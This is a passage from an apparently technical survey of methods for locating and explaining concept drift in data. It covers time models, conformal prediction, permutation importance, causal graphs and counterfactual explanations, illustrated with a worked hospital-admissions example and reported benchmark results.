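LDD-DIS, a method from 2017, replaces the boxes with neighbourhoods. For each record, it finds the $k$ most similar records from both periods together. An earlier record's score is the number of later neighbours divided by the number of earlier ones, minus 1. For a later record, the ratio is inverted. A score of zero means that the neighbourhood has equal numbers of records from both periods. In the hospital example, if all neighbours come from the patient's own group, an earlier patient scores 2 in the older emergency group, −0.5 in the older planned group and 0 in either younger group. The method then shuffles the dates, recomputes the scores to see how much they vary by chance, and flags the records whose real scores fall outside that range.

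Neighbourhoods adapt to the shape of the data, but their size is a compromise. With 50 neighbours, the share of later ones has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points from chance alone, so the older planned patients' 33 percent is only a little more than two standard deviations from 50. Larger neighbourhoods are less noisy but include patients from other groups. Irrelevant features are a problem here too, because if two features out of twenty have drifted, a patient's nearest neighbours are mostly people who resemble the patient in the other eighteen.

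### Letting a time model form the groups

A model trained to predict the date can learn to ignore features that carry no information about it. In *Localization of Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) showed that localisation reduces to training such a model. In the simplest version, the analyst predicts each record's date with a model trained on all the others, and computes $i(x)$ from the predicted probabilities. To test whether the result could be due to chance, the analyst runs a permutation test, shuffling the dates many times and recomputing $i(x)$ each time. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles in which $i(x)$ is at least as large as the real value. For decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour models, a formula can replace the shuffling.

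Because of overfitting, the analyst cannot use the same records to form a group and to test it, and so has to divide them between training and testing. Suppose 100 test records fall into ten leaves, ten in each. At the 5 percent level, a leaf passes the test only if at least nine of its ten records come from the same period. A leaf of older emergency patients, three quarters of whom come from the later period, would pass only 24 percent of the time. Using more test records would help, but with fewer left for training, the leaves would fit the drift less well. A common workaround is to average the scores of a random forest, but this is a heuristic without a proper test.

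Hinder and Hammer (2021), in *Concept Drift Segmentation via Kolmogorov-Trees*, proposed a decision tree that compares the dates of the cases on the two sides of each possible split with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds the largest gap, over all dates, between the shares of cases on each side that had arrived by that date. The tree splits where this gap is largest, and its leaves are the drift segments. An ordinary decision tree trained to predict several powers of time does a similar job. Hinder and colleagues show that its squared error limits how much information about the date the leaves can miss, apart from a term that vanishes as the number of powers grows.

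On the hospital data, a split by age has a gap of zero because half the patients on each side come from the later period. A split by type of admission has a gap of 0.24 because 67 percent of emergency patients and 43 percent of planned patients come from the later period. The tree therefore splits by admission first and then by age, which separates all four groups. The two leaves for younger patients have the same history.

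Segmentation suits gradual drift and also helps when drift affects the whole space. *One or two things we know about concept drift* gives an example where the data move from the upper half of the space to the lower left, then to the lower right, then back to the lower left. Localisation alone is useless here because every point is affected, but segmentation separates three areas with different histories.

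### Conformal prediction

In 2026, Hinder and colleagues replaced the separate test for each group with a single comparison across all groups. They use conformal prediction, a technique that gives each case a set of possible labels instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the true label. If a case's set contains "after" but not "before", the analyst can rule out the earlier period. A case that hasn't drifted is equally likely in both periods, so its features should not rule out either.

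The method draws a random sample of the records with replacement and trains a time model $f$ on it. The records left out of the draw serve for calibration. For a left-out record $x_i$ and a period $c$, let $n_c$ be the number of other left-out records that really come from $c$. The p-value for that period is

$$p_c(x_i) = \frac{1 + \#\{k : f(c \mid x_k) \le f(c \mid x_i)\}}{1 + n_c},$$

where $k$ runs over those $n_c$ records. It is small if the model considers $c$ less likely for $x_i$ than for nearly every record that really comes from $c$. The reasoning behind it is about ranks. If $x_i$ does come from $c$, it is interchangeable with the other left-out records from $c$, since the model saw none of them in training. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank among theirs, and the chance that it falls in the lowest 5 percent is at most 5 percent.

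The p-value for localisation is the smaller of the two, $\min_c p_c(x_i)$, because ruling out either period is enough. The procedure runs many times with new draws, and each record gets the median of its p-values. Hinder and colleagues treat the minimum as an ordinary p-value, which produces too many false alarms. If nothing has drifted, a record has a 5 percent chance of looking too late for the first period and another 5 percent chance of looking too early for the second. An analyst who wants a 5 percent false-alarm rate in a single draw should therefore double the minimum.

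Conformal prediction leaves more data for training because it has less to estimate from the remaining records. A test in each leaf needs enough records in that leaf, whereas conformal prediction uses every left-out record to calibrate the same one-dimensional score, wherever the record lies in the input space. If the analyst draws 500 records with replacement from a dataset of 500, about 184 are left out, or 92 per period, and each record's score is compared with all of them. Split among ten leaves, the left-out records would number about 18 per leaf. The method also works with any model that produces a score, including neural networks, which do not sort cases into groups.

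Conformal p-values can establish drift only for cases that are nearly absent from one of the periods. When a kind of case has merely become more or less common, they are useful only for ranking. In the hospital example, a perfect time model gives older emergency patients a probability of 0.25 for "before", the lowest of any group. But 10 percent of the patients who came before the change belong to this group and have the same score, so the p-value is about 0.10. It is 0.20 for older planned patients and 0.60 for younger patients. The order is right, but no affected patient falls below 0.05, however many records there are. A permutation test on the same groups would become more certain with every additional patient.

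### How well the methods work

*One or two things we know about concept drift* compares three of these methods on a simple problem. Points are spread evenly over a square, and at a known time the square shifts along its diagonal. Points in the overlap of the old and new squares count as unaffected, and all others as drifting. The survey varies the size of the shift, the number of records, the number of irrelevant features, and a rotation that spreads the drift over correlated features. It scores each method by ROC-AUC, here the probability that a drifting point ranks above an unaffected one.

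The time model, a random forest, performed best overall. LDD-DIS hardly ever reached 0.6, and kdq-trees did only slightly better than chance. All three improved almost linearly as the shift grew, and the forest improved fastest when the data were not rotated. Irrelevant features hurt every method, but the forest still did moderately well on unrotated data because it could learn to ignore those features.

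Rotation removed most of this advantage. With windows of 150 records or more, the forest's score dropped sharply between no rotation and half rotation, then stayed low. A forest splits on one feature at a time, so it has to approximate a slanted border with many small steps, each of which needs data. Extra records helped the forest a great deal without rotation but only moderately with it. Rotation barely changed the other two methods' scores, which were already low. An analyst who suspects that a relationship between features has changed can give the trees combined features to split on, such as the difference between two sensor readings.

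The 2026 experiments of Hinder and colleagues use images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and NINCO, a set of photographs of objects outside the standard ImageNet categories. From each, the team picked one class that appears throughout, one that appears only before the change and one that appears only after it. They also built a harder stream, Fish-Head, from ten ImageNet classes. Nine of these do not drift, while the tenth, a fish called the tench, faces one way before the change and the other way after it. For NINCO and Fish-Head, a pretrained network called DINOv2 first turned each image into a list of numbers. The team ran every experiment 500 times.

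| Image stream | Images | Drifting images | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 120 | 10 | Conformal, neural network |
| NINCO | 120 | 10 | Conformal, neural network |
| Fish-Head | 500 | 98 | Conformal, decision trees |

Conformal prediction performed best on all three streams, but only when used with the right model. With decision trees, it beat the permutation test on NINCO but did rather poorly on Fashion-MNIST. On Fish-Head, the permutation test with decision trees beat conformal prediction with either a neural network or a random forest. The comparison used 100 random draws, which is too few for conformal prediction with decision trees. With 5,000 draws, the median ROC-AUC of that method on Fish-Head settled at about 0.90. Reaching that score takes a lot of computation because each draw requires training another model.

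Fish-Head needed more images than the other two streams even though a larger share of them drifted, a fifth instead of a twelfth. A straight boundary in the network's numbers can separate the left-facing fish, the right-facing fish and everything else, but that boundary is probably hard to find. DINOv2 describes each image with 384 numbers, and with so many, a straight boundary can usually separate 500 images by date even if the dates are random. When one kind of object replaces another, the real difference is large enough to stand out from these accidental ones, but the direction of a fish's head is a much smaller difference. Methods that group similar images also miss it, because a group of tench contains fish facing both ways, and its dates balance out just as they do for the hospital's over-65s.

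Neither set of experiments tests the kind of drift in the hospital example. The drifting cases in the experiments occur in only one of the two periods, whereas older patients occur in both and only their number changes. The conformal method's success on images is therefore weak evidence that it would work on data like the hospital's, for which a time model with a permutation test is the safer choice. The conformal method has performed better on images in which something new has appeared.

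ROC-AUC also measures only how well cases are ranked. An analyst who wants a list of affected cases has to choose a cut-off, and the list can include many false alarms. If 10 of 120 images are drifting, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag five or six of the other 110. Even if it found all 10 drifting images, about a third of its list would be wrong. Starting with the highest-ranked cases and looking at what they have in common is usually better.

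## Finding the features that changed

A list of affected cases is of little use to an engineer who looks after two hundred sensors and needs to know which one to check. Similarly, the hospital's analyst may know that the drift lies among the over-65s without knowing which of the recorded facts about them changed.

### Testing one feature at a time

The simplest method compares the old and new values of each feature separately. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes the usual tests. For a numeric feature, such as blood pressure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of records at or below each value in the two periods and finds the largest difference. For a categorical feature, a chi-squared test compares the counts in each period with the counts expected if nothing had changed.

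Testing many features produces false alarms, because at the 5 percent level one in twenty stable features fails by chance, on average. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of features, because it needs no assumption about how the tests depend on each other. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) points out that the correction is stricter than necessary when features are correlated, so real changes can go undetected.

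In the hospital example, emergency admissions rise from 20 to 40 percent of patients. The chi-squared statistic for this change is 95, above the threshold of 3.8 for significance at the 5 percent level. For "over 65" the statistic is zero, because half the patients are over 65 in both periods. The tests therefore identify only "emergency admission" as changed and don't show that the whole rise occurred among the over-65s.

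Drift can even leave the distribution of each feature unchanged. *Analysis of Drifting Features* (Hinder, Jakob and Hammer, 2020) describes two clusters of points that lie at the lower left and upper right of a square before the change, and at the lower right and upper left after it. The data look the same as before along either axis alone.

One remedy is to test each feature within groups defined by another. *One or two things we know about concept drift* describes a version of Webb and colleagues' distance that does this. The average distance is 0.20 for emergency admission within each age group. For age within each type of admission, it is 0.19, because the share of over-65s rose from 50 to 75 percent among emergencies and fell from 50 to 33 percent among planned admissions. The test now identifies both features. But the 376 features in Ozechi's transaction data form 70,500 pairs, and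 some changes involve three or more features.

Single-feature tests can also flag too many features. Many of the features that Ozechi found to have shifted may have changed only because they are correlated with others, and the tests cannot show whether this is the case.

They are better suited to choosing features before anyone trains a model. In *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) score each feature of network traffic by how far its distribution moves from step to step and how far it has moved from its starting point. Including the second distance keeps slow, steady drift from being mistaken for stability. In the last test interval, cyberattack detectors built on the most stable features scored 0.60 on their measure of retained performance, compared with 0.38 for detectors built on the basic traffic features.

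### Permutation importance

The time model already combines the features, so an analyst can measure how much its predictions depend on each of them. *Permutation importance* is the amount by which a model's performance falls when someone shuffles the values of one feature among the cases. Shuffling keeps the feature's overall distribution but breaks its links with the date and with the other features. For feature $j$ and $N$ held-out records, the estimate is

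$$\hat\phi_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(h(x_n^{(-j)},\,x_{\pi(n)}^{(j)}),\,t_n\big) - \ell\big(h(x_n),\,t_n\big)\Big],$$

where $h$ is the time model, $t_n$ is the true period, $\ell$ is the error on one record, and $\pi(n)$ is the record that supplies the shuffled value. The analyst repeats the shuffle several times and averages the results. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, show that this average is slightly too low, because in a random shuffle one record on average keeps its own value. Multiplying by $N/(N-1)$ corrects this, which matters for 20 records but hardly for 2,000.

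In the hospital example, the ideal time model predicts "after" for older emergency patients and "before" for older planned patients. For younger patients, it can do no better than chance. It is correct for 60 percent of all records.

Suppose the analyst shuffles "emergency". Each older patient now has a 30 percent chance of being marked as an emergency, whichever period the patient came from. Half the older patients come from each period, so the predictions for them are right half the time, as are the coin tosses for younger patients. Accuracy falls by 10 points, to 50 percent.

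If the analyst shuffles "over 65" instead, half of the 600 emergency patients count as older. The model predicts "after" for these 300 and is right for 200, because two thirds of all emergencies came after the change. Half of the 1,400 planned patients also count as older, and the model predicts "before" for these 700 and is right for 400. It guesses at random for the other 1,000 patients and gets 500 right. It is therefore right for 1,100 of 2,000 patients, or 55 percent, so shuffling age lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points. Permutation importance therefore detects age, which the single-feature test missed.

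The two drops from shuffling each feature add up to 15 points, although the model was only 10 points better than chance, because the drift lies in the combination of the features and shuffling either one disrupts it. It would therefore be wrong to treat the drops as shares and say that age accounts for a third of the drift.

The result also depends on the time model. The logistic regression from the earlier comparison is also right 60 percent of the time, but its predictions depend only on the type of admission. Shuffling age changes none of them, so the importance of age is zero. A good decision tree can have the same problem. If chance variation in the training data gives younger emergency patients a probability of 0.51 and younger planned patients 0.49, the tree makes the same predictions as the logistic regression. An analyst can avoid this by measuring the error of the probabilities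 instead of counting right and wrong answers. For the ideal time model, shuffling "emergency" raises the mean squared error by 0.040 and shuffling "over 65" raises it by 0.019. A change of 0.01 in the tree's probabilities would barely change these figures.

Correlated features cause two further problems. If the records contain "emergency admission" and an exact copy of it under another name, a model may use only one of them, and the other gets an importance of zero. If the model uses both, its performance drops less when one is shuffled, so each looks less important than it is. Shuffling can also create impossible cases. If the hospital recorded pregnancy, shuffling age would produce pregnant patients over 65, and the model's predictions for them would be arbitrary.

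### Importance on a continuous stream

Ordinary permutation importance requires a complete set of records. Fumagalli and colleagues designed an incremental version, iPFI, for models that keep learning as data arrive. For each new case and each feature, it works as follows:

1. Draw an earlier case at random from a small store.
2. Copy that case's value of the feature into the new case, and measure how much the model's error rises.
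3. Add this rise, $\lambda_t$, to a running average: $\hat\phi_t = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\phi_{t-1} + \alpha\,\lambda_t$.
4. Put the new case into the store in place of a randomly chosen old one, and update the model.

The parameter $\alpha$ sets how quickly older cases lose weight in the average. A window of $N$ cases corresponds to $\alpha = 2/(N+1)$. In the experiments, values from 0.001 to 0.01 worked well, or windows of about 2,000 to 200 cases. After a sudden change in a feature's importance, the average covers half the distance to the new value in 69 cases at $\alpha = 0.01$ and in 693 cases at $\alpha = 0.001$.

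Under drift, estimates of feature importance depend on which past cases are stored. Fumagalli and colleagues compared a store that favours recent cases with one that draws evenly from the whole past. In a stream of electricity prices, they swapped the values of the most important feature with those of another. Only the store that favoured recent cases gave estimates that matched ordinary permutation importance computed over intervals. The other store's estimates differed because it combined outdated values with new records, producing cases that no longer occurred.

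Fumagalli and colleagues built iPFI for models that predict an outcome. In 2023, Hinder and colleagues used it to explain drift by applying it to a time model that learns continuously. In a simulated water network, this method identified the faulty sensors after some delay.

### Features that induce drift and features that follow it

Some features change only because others do. Hinder, Jakob and Hammer give the example of a closed gas cylinder. If someone heats it, the temperature rises and the pressure rises with it. Both readings drift, but the relation between them stays the same. The temperature is a *drift-inducing* feature, and the pressure merely follows. (The literature calls such followers "faithfully drifting".)

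In the hospital example, suppose the records also show whether each patient came by ambulance. In both periods, 70 percent of emergency patients and 5 percent of planned patients come by ambulance, regardless of age. Because emergency patients make up a larger share of the second period, ambulance arrivals rise from 18 to 31 percent of all patients, and a single-feature test flags the change. But ambulance use within each type of admission is the same, so once the type is known, whether a patient came by ambulance gives no further information about the date.

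The formal definition uses exactly this idea. A set of features $S$ induces the drift if the remaining features are independent of time given $S$:

$$T \perp X_{\text{rest}} \mid X_S .$$

The smallest such set is the shortest complete list of features an analyst can report. "Emergency admission" alone does not qualify, because the share of over-65s among emergencies rose from 50 to 75 percent, and neither does "over 65" alone. The two features together qualify, so the analyst can leave out "ambulance".

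*Feature Selection for Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder and Hammer, 2023) defines the *drift intensity* of a set of features as the average of $i(x)$, the number of bits a record reveals about its date, computed from those features alone. This equals the mutual information between those features and time.

| Features | Drift intensity (bits) |
|---|---|
| Over 65 | 0 |
| Ambulance | 0.017 |
| Emergency | 0.035 |
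| Over 65, ambulance | 0.029 |
| Emergency, ambulance | 0.035 |
| Over 65, emergency | 0.062 |
| All three | 0.062 |

Hinder and Hammer define a feature as drifting if adding it to some set of features raises the intensity. All three features drift by this definition. Age contributes nothing alone but raises the intensity by 0.027 bits when added to "emergency". "Ambulance" raises it when added to an empty set or to age, but not when "emergency" is already in the set. Hinder and Hammer also prove that adding a feature never lowers the intensity, and raises it exactly when the feature's relation to those already in the set has changed over time.

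These definitions match an older theory of feature selection, in which a feature is *strongly relevant* to a target if it carries information about the target that no combination of other features can replace. It is *weakly relevant* if it becomes informative only when certain other features are missing. With time as the target, strongly relevant features induce drift, weakly relevant features follow it, and irrelevant features do not drift. An analyst can therefore use existing feature-selection software with the date as the target.

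The match requires that every combination of feature values be possible. An exact copy of "emergency admission" breaks this condition because the two columns always have the same value. Either column could then go into the smallest set, and neither would be strongly relevant. The same problem arises with the gas cylinder if its temperature and pressure determine each other exactly. The data would fit a change that began with the pressure as well as one that began with the temperature, and only knowledge of physics could show which was right.

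Hinder, Jakob and Hammer also tried the distinction on a million poker hands sorted by value, so that the mix of hands drifted strongly. Two algorithms both classified the ranks of the last two cards as followers. This makes sense because the cards within each hand were sorted too, and the first cards and the hand's value limit what the last ones can be.

### Evidence from planted changes

In 2023, Hinder and colleagues ran the first broad test of feature importance for drift. They took streams from seven datasets, including electricity prices, forest cover and weather, shuffled them to remove any existing drift, and then altered one to five features in each stream. They ran each setting 200 times. The table shows the average ROC-AUC for a small neural network with ordinary permutation importance.

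| What happened to the features | One feature changed | Five features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fixed shift | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shift of three standard deviations | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Shift of one standard deviation | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| All values set to zero | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Random noise added | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Values shuffled | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The task got harder as more features changed, probably because the changed features make each other redundant. If five sensors all drop to zero at once, a time model can date a record from any one of them. A decision tree, which tends to use one feature and stop, scored only 0.60 when five features were set to zero.

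The last row is the most relevant to the hospital. Shuffling a feature's values breaks its links with the other features but leaves its own distribution unchanged. Single-feature tests cannot detect this kind of change, and the neural network hardly detected it either. A random forest did better, scoring 0.84 for one shuffled feature, while a decision tree scored 0.66.

The lasso stayed at chance with ordinary permutation importance for every kind of change, but reached about 0.65 with iPFI. Hinder and colleagues conclude that the batch methods do not outperform iPFI, but the average does not show how widely the methods differ in individual cases. When five features shifted by one standard deviation, a decision tree scored 0.94 with iPFI and 0.71 with ordinary permutation importance. When the change was noise, a random forest scored 0.43 with iPFI and 0.69 without it.

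The second experiment used six random Bayesian networks with 25 features each, in which each feature depends on a few others through a randomly generated rule. The team made the rules for some features depend on time, and the effects spread to other features. When every feature connected to the change counted as drifting, a random forest with permutation importance scored 0.59 to 0.72. When the team removed the features only indirectly affected, the scores rose to 0.78 to 0.91.

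Much of that gap comes from the scoring. Followers don't improve a good time model that already has the features that induce the drift, so the model ranks them low. The first scoring rule counts this as an error. The team reports that the gap disappears if only the directly affected features and their parents in the network count as drifting.

Results for iPFI on these networks were erratic. They ranged from 0.32 to 0.99 with a lasso, and fell to 0.08 with a decision tree on one network, where the ranking was almost exactly backwards. This may be because successive cases in a stream have nearly the same date, so a model that keeps updating can predict the present date quite well without using any features. The features' measured importance then has little to do with drift. Until someone explains these failures, ordinary permutation importance on two fixed periods is the safer choice.

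*On the Fine Structure of Drifting Features* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) later tested how well methods find drift-inducing features and, separately, how well they find all drifting features, including those that drift only because others do. The experiment used samples of 500 cases from simpler networks with linear rules. It compared permutation importance with Boruta, an algorithm that checks whether a feature is more useful to a forest than shuffled copies of the features are. When time directly affected one feature and connections were sparse, Boruta found the drift-inducing features with an average ROC-AUC of 0.92, against 0.74 for permutation importance. With five affected features and dense connections, both scored 0.61. Permutation importance was better than Boruta at finding all drifting features in the dense networks. Measuring each feature's information about time separately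 gave a ROC-AUC between 0.52 and 0.57 for drift-inducing features, which is partly to be expected because some of them drift only in relation to others.

Telling followers from inducers takes more data and computation than ranking features. Hinder and colleagues (2020) used conditional independence tests on 10,000 cases per network to classify features as inducing, following or stable. The overall F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong labels, was between 0.79 and 0.91, and each run took one and a half to two minutes. A method based on random forests took about 20 seconds but scored between 0.41 and 0.72, and it identified almost no followers on four of the six networks.

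Selecting features can improve drift detection even when the selection is imperfect. Hinder and Hammer added 250 irrelevant features to samples of weather data, and the ROC-AUC of a drift detector that compared all features jointly fell to 0.52. The detector scored 0.89 when it used only the feature that a forest ranked highest.

A score that counts only exact matches gives no credit for choosing a feature closely correlated with the right one. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) therefore reports both the share of planted features a method finds and the correlation between the features it chooses and the planted ones. In most settings, the paper's method found the planted features more often than two earlier methods did.

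### Time as a node in a causal graph

By the definitions above, "over 65" is a drift-inducing feature of the hospital's data. This is statistically correct, but it is an odd explanation because the patients' ages did not change. An operator would rather know that emergency admissions changed in a way that depends on age. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* makes this distinction by treating time as a node in a causal graph.

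In such a graph, an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects, and nothing in the graph may cause itself by a roundabout route. The causes of a feature are its *parents*, and its effects are its *children*. Time has no parents, because nothing in the records can change the date. If the graph is correct, time has children exactly when there is drift. The procedure is short:

1. Run a causal-discovery algorithm on the dated records, with time as one of the features.
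2. Take the children of time. They are the core of the explanation.
3. Take the other parents of those children. They are the conditions on which the change depends.
4. If a complete intervention is wanted, also collect all the ancestors of the children.

Each feature in the graph has a rule that gives its distribution for any values of its parents. The core consists of the children of time, and it is the smallest set of features whose rules need to change to turn the data of one period into the data of another.

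The fourth step answers the harder question of what someone would have to control to reproduce a period by intervention. In the paper's example, a sprinkler switches off when it rains, and a timer also switches it off in the evening, which leaves the street dry. Turning the sprinkler on would wet the street, but running it regardless of the weather would create a new drift in the relation between sprinkler and rain. A complete intervention therefore has to control the weather too, while a conditional one only has to take it into account.

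For the hospital, the graph has arrows from time and from "over 65" to "emergency admission". The core is emergency admission and the condition is age. The condition is needed to reproduce the later period. Making 40 percent of the earlier patients emergencies regardless of age would give 200 older and 200 younger emergency patients, instead of the real 300 and 100.

The PC algorithm, the classic causal-discovery method that the team used, can recover this graph from the counts. It starts by linking every pair of nodes, then deletes a link if the two nodes are independent, either outright or given some other features. Half the patients are over 65 in both periods, so age and time are independent and the algorithm deletes the link between them. But among emergency patients alone, they are dependent. When two independent variables become dependent given a third, the arrows must run from both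 of them into the third. The unchanged share of over-65s, which made the single-feature test fail, therefore allows the algorithm to find the direction of the arrows.

If the hospital adds "ambulance" to the records, it becomes a child of "emergency admission" with no direct link to time, so it drops out of the explanation. The feature relevance method gives nearly the same answer. Its strongly relevant features are the children of time (here emergency admission) and their other parents (here age). The causal graph also shows which feature's rule changed and which feature the new rule depends on.

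The parents also help to interpret the change. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives the example of an online service whose users become more active. If the service has attracted more young people and each age group is as active as before, the change began with the users' ages. If the ages are the same but activity has risen, how activity depends on age has changed, perhaps because of a hidden influence or a fault in the software that computes activity.

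To test the causal method, the team sampled data from networks fitted to two public datasets and changed selected rules at a known point. The Adult dataset contains census records with 13 features, and the streams sampled from its network had about 48,800 cases. The Portuguese student dataset has 31 features, and its streams had only 5,000 cases. The team ran each scenario ten times.

| Planted change | Correct result | Runs |
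|---|---|---|
| Women more likely to work in science and technology | Time linked to occupation | 9 of 10 |
| Inflation raises money amounts | Time linked to capital gains, capital losses and income | 8 of 10 |
| Girls get extra school support | Time linked to school support, with sex as the condition | 10 of 10 |

In the other two inflation runs, the algorithm missed only capital gains. It never linked time to an unrelated feature. A fourth scenario, with extra support for boys, gave results similar to those from the scenario for girls.

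These results are surprisingly good given how poorly the same algorithm recovered the rest of the graphs. On the original data, without the time variable, it found only 19 of the 38 arrows in Adult, reversed nine and missed ten. On the student data, it found 8 of 26, reversed 16, missed two and added three that do not exist. The explanation depends only on the arrows close to the time variable, and the planted changes were strong, so errors elsewhere did little harm. Errors are more likely to affect the conditions than the core. If the algorithm reverses the arrow between a changed feature and one of its parents, that parent disappears from the list of conditions. An analyst can at least prevent arrows into time easily, by forbidding them before the search begins.

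The networks that generated the data also satisfied the method's assumptions, so tests with planted changes cannot show how often real records satisfy them. The assumption that time has no causes fails if a patient's condition affects the date of the record. For example, a hospital that postpones planned operations for frail patients moves their records from the earlier period to the later one. Frailty is then a cause of the recorded date, and forcing the arrow to run from date to frailty gives a false explanation.

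The records must also include every common cause of the features in them. Suppose a nursing home opens near a hospital, and its residents often arrive as emergencies and are often confused. If the hospital records both features but not where patients live, time will appear to act directly on each. The method will report two separate changes instead of one, and neither is the place to intervene. Even when an unrecorded cause affects only one feature, the method can trace the change back only to that feature.

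A third assumption, called faithfulness, is that effects do not cancel out. Suppose emergencies had risen from 20 to 30 percent among older patients and fallen from 20 to 10 percent among younger ones. The overall share of emergencies would still be 20 percent, and half the patients would still be over 65. The PC algorithm would find both features independent of time, delete both links and report no drift. A flexible time model could still date 55 percent of the records correctly, and shuffling either feature would lower its accuracy by 5 points. When a time model does better than chance but the causal search finds no links to time, the time model's result is more trustworthy.

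Finally, one graph must describe the whole dataset. The team acknowledges that real data may need different graphs for different groups, and suggests finding these subgroups and explaining the drift in each. Each search would then have fewer records to work with, and causal discovery already did badly on the student data with 5,000.

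## Showing the change through examples, concepts and rules

A list of changed features is useful to the hospital because its staff know what "emergency admission" means. But a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 features, each the strength of one colour at one point. Reporting that feature 80,412 has drifted would not help anyone, because the same pixel may belong to a fox in one image and to a wall in the next. Text has the same problem once a language model has converted each document into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, because the individual numbers have no names.

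Feature importance also doesn't show the direction of a change. In the hospital data, shuffling "emergency admission" lowers the ideal time model's accuracy by 10 points. If the two periods were swapped, so that the share of emergencies among the over-65s fell from 60 to 20 percent, accuracy would still drop by 10 points. For a yes/no feature, an analyst can find the direction by comparing counts, but images have nothing so simple to count. Hinder and colleagues describe a stream of images in which a method marks a fox as relevant to the drift, but the mark doesn't show whether the fox's fur changed colour or the foxes disappeared.

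### Pairs of contrasting cases

A counterfactual does show the direction, because it puts an old and a new version of a case side by side. Hinder, Artelt and colleagues (2022), in *Contrasting Explanation of Concept Drift*, produce such pairs automatically:

1. Localise the drift with a time model, and set aside the cases that could come from either period.
2. Cluster the remaining cases, separately for each period.
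3. Pick a typical case, or *prototype*, from each cluster.
4. Alter each prototype as little as possible until the time model assigns it to the other period.

The fourth step looks for the case $x'$ that minimises

$$\ell\big(h(x'),\,t'\big) + \lambda\, d(x',x),$$

where $x$ is the prototype, $h$ is the time model and $t'$ is the other period. The loss $\ell$ is large if the model does not assign $x'$ to $t'$, $d$ measures how much the two cases differ, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims.

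The first step is necessary because almost any case has a counterfactual. The time model gives an unaffected case a probability near 0.5, so even a meaningless change can move it across 0.5. For the third step, Hinder and Hammer define a good prototype as a local maximum of $P(x)\,i(x)$, where $i(x)$ is the information that a case gives about its date. A one-off case from last week has a high $i(x)$ but a tiny $P(x)$.

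The hospital's drift has two prototypes, an older emergency patient from the later period and an older planned patient from the earlier one. Changing the emergency patient's admission to "planned" lowers the ideal probability of "after" from 0.75 to 0.33, which moves the patient to the earlier period. Making the patient younger lowers it only to 0.5, which favours neither period. The method therefore correctly contrasts the two older patients. If it used the logistic regression from the earlier comparison, which wrongly assigns younger emergency patients to the later period, it would also present a pair of younger patients.

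Even the correct pair leaves out the amounts. It may also lead readers to think that the people who used to book their admissions now arrive as emergencies. But the records would look the same if 200 older patients had moved to another hospital and 200 different ones had begun to arrive as emergencies.

On images, an unrestricted search may find tiny, scattered pixel changes that reverse the model's answer but that no person can see. One remedy is to choose the counterfactual from real, recorded cases. The digit experiment does this with MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The digits 1, 3 and 4 occur before the change, and 7, 8 and 4 after it. With a decision tree as the time model, the method selected only 1s, 3s, 7s and 8s, correctly leaving out the 4s. It tended to pair 1 with 7 and 3 with 8. It also left out the 4s when the images were first compressed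 with an autoencoder, a network that reduces each image to a few numbers and restores the image from them.

The pairs match 1s with 7s because the two are close under the distance measure. The data show only that two digits vanished and two others appeared, not that 7s rather than 8s replaced the 1s. Hinder and colleagues therefore claim too much when they say that the pairs show exactly the replacement that makes up the drift.

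Another remedy is to search among the numerical inputs that an image generator can turn into realistic pictures. In 2023, Hinder and colleagues tried this on photographs from ImageNet. Dogs, cats, hamsters and three kinds of wolf appeared throughout the stream, red foxes only before the change, and grey foxes only after it. A pretrained network converted the photographs into numbers, a decision tree served as the time model, and BigGAN generated the counterfactuals. The method correctly picked out the foxes. It mainly changed the colour of the fur and barely altered the animal's posture, so a viewer can see the difference at once.

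The team's version of BigGAN takes the class of an image into account, and the drift consisted of replacing one class with another. The team questions whether the approach would work as well for drift that the generator is not designed to produce, so drift caused by a scratched lens, for example, would be a harder test.

Pairs can also show how named features changed. Hinder and Hammer matched Australian electricity records from before and after the national market opened. Old records had close matches among the new ones, but many new records had none among the old. The new market had therefore widened the range of Victorian demand and of the power transferred between states, while the old conditions still occurred. Matching in only one direction would not have shown this. The pairs hardly differed in the Victorian price, although the drift map of Webb and colleagues shows that it changed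 too. A feature that changes by small amounts adds little to the distance between two cases, so counterfactuals can miss it.

The numerical evidence comes from simulated sensor faults. Hinder and colleagues drew two windows of 500 weather records, altered one feature, and flagged the features that appeared in significantly more counterfactuals than average. Over 100 runs, the mean F1 score was 1.00 when they set the feature to zero, 0.90 when they shifted it and 0.87 when they added noise. When they wrongly marked 40 percent of the records as unaffected, only the score for noise fell, to 0.80. The scores are good, but a single altered feature is the easiest case for feature importance.

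### CADE and cases unlike any known class

Both the time model and the counterfactual search need a reasonable number of new cases. Security analysts often have only a few samples of a new kind of malware, and these may be so far from everything known that no small change moves them across the model's decision boundary. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) therefore explains a sample's distance from the known data instead of the decision boundary. The method predates the general framework for drift explanation and works on individual cases.

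CADE first trains an autoencoder on labelled classes, such as malware families. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct its input while keeping a penalty low for each pair of training cases. If $d$ is the distance between the compressed versions of the two cases, the penalty is $d^2$ for a pair from the same class and $\max(0,\,m-d)^2$ for a pair from different classes. This pulls each class into a tight group and pushes different classes at least $m$ apart. CADE counts a new case as drifting if it is unusually far from the centre of every class, relative to that class's spread.

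To explain such a case, CADE takes the training case closest to the centre of the nearest class and copies some of its feature values into the new case. It searches for a small set of features whose replacement brings the new case as close as possible to that centre, and these features explain how the case differs from the class.

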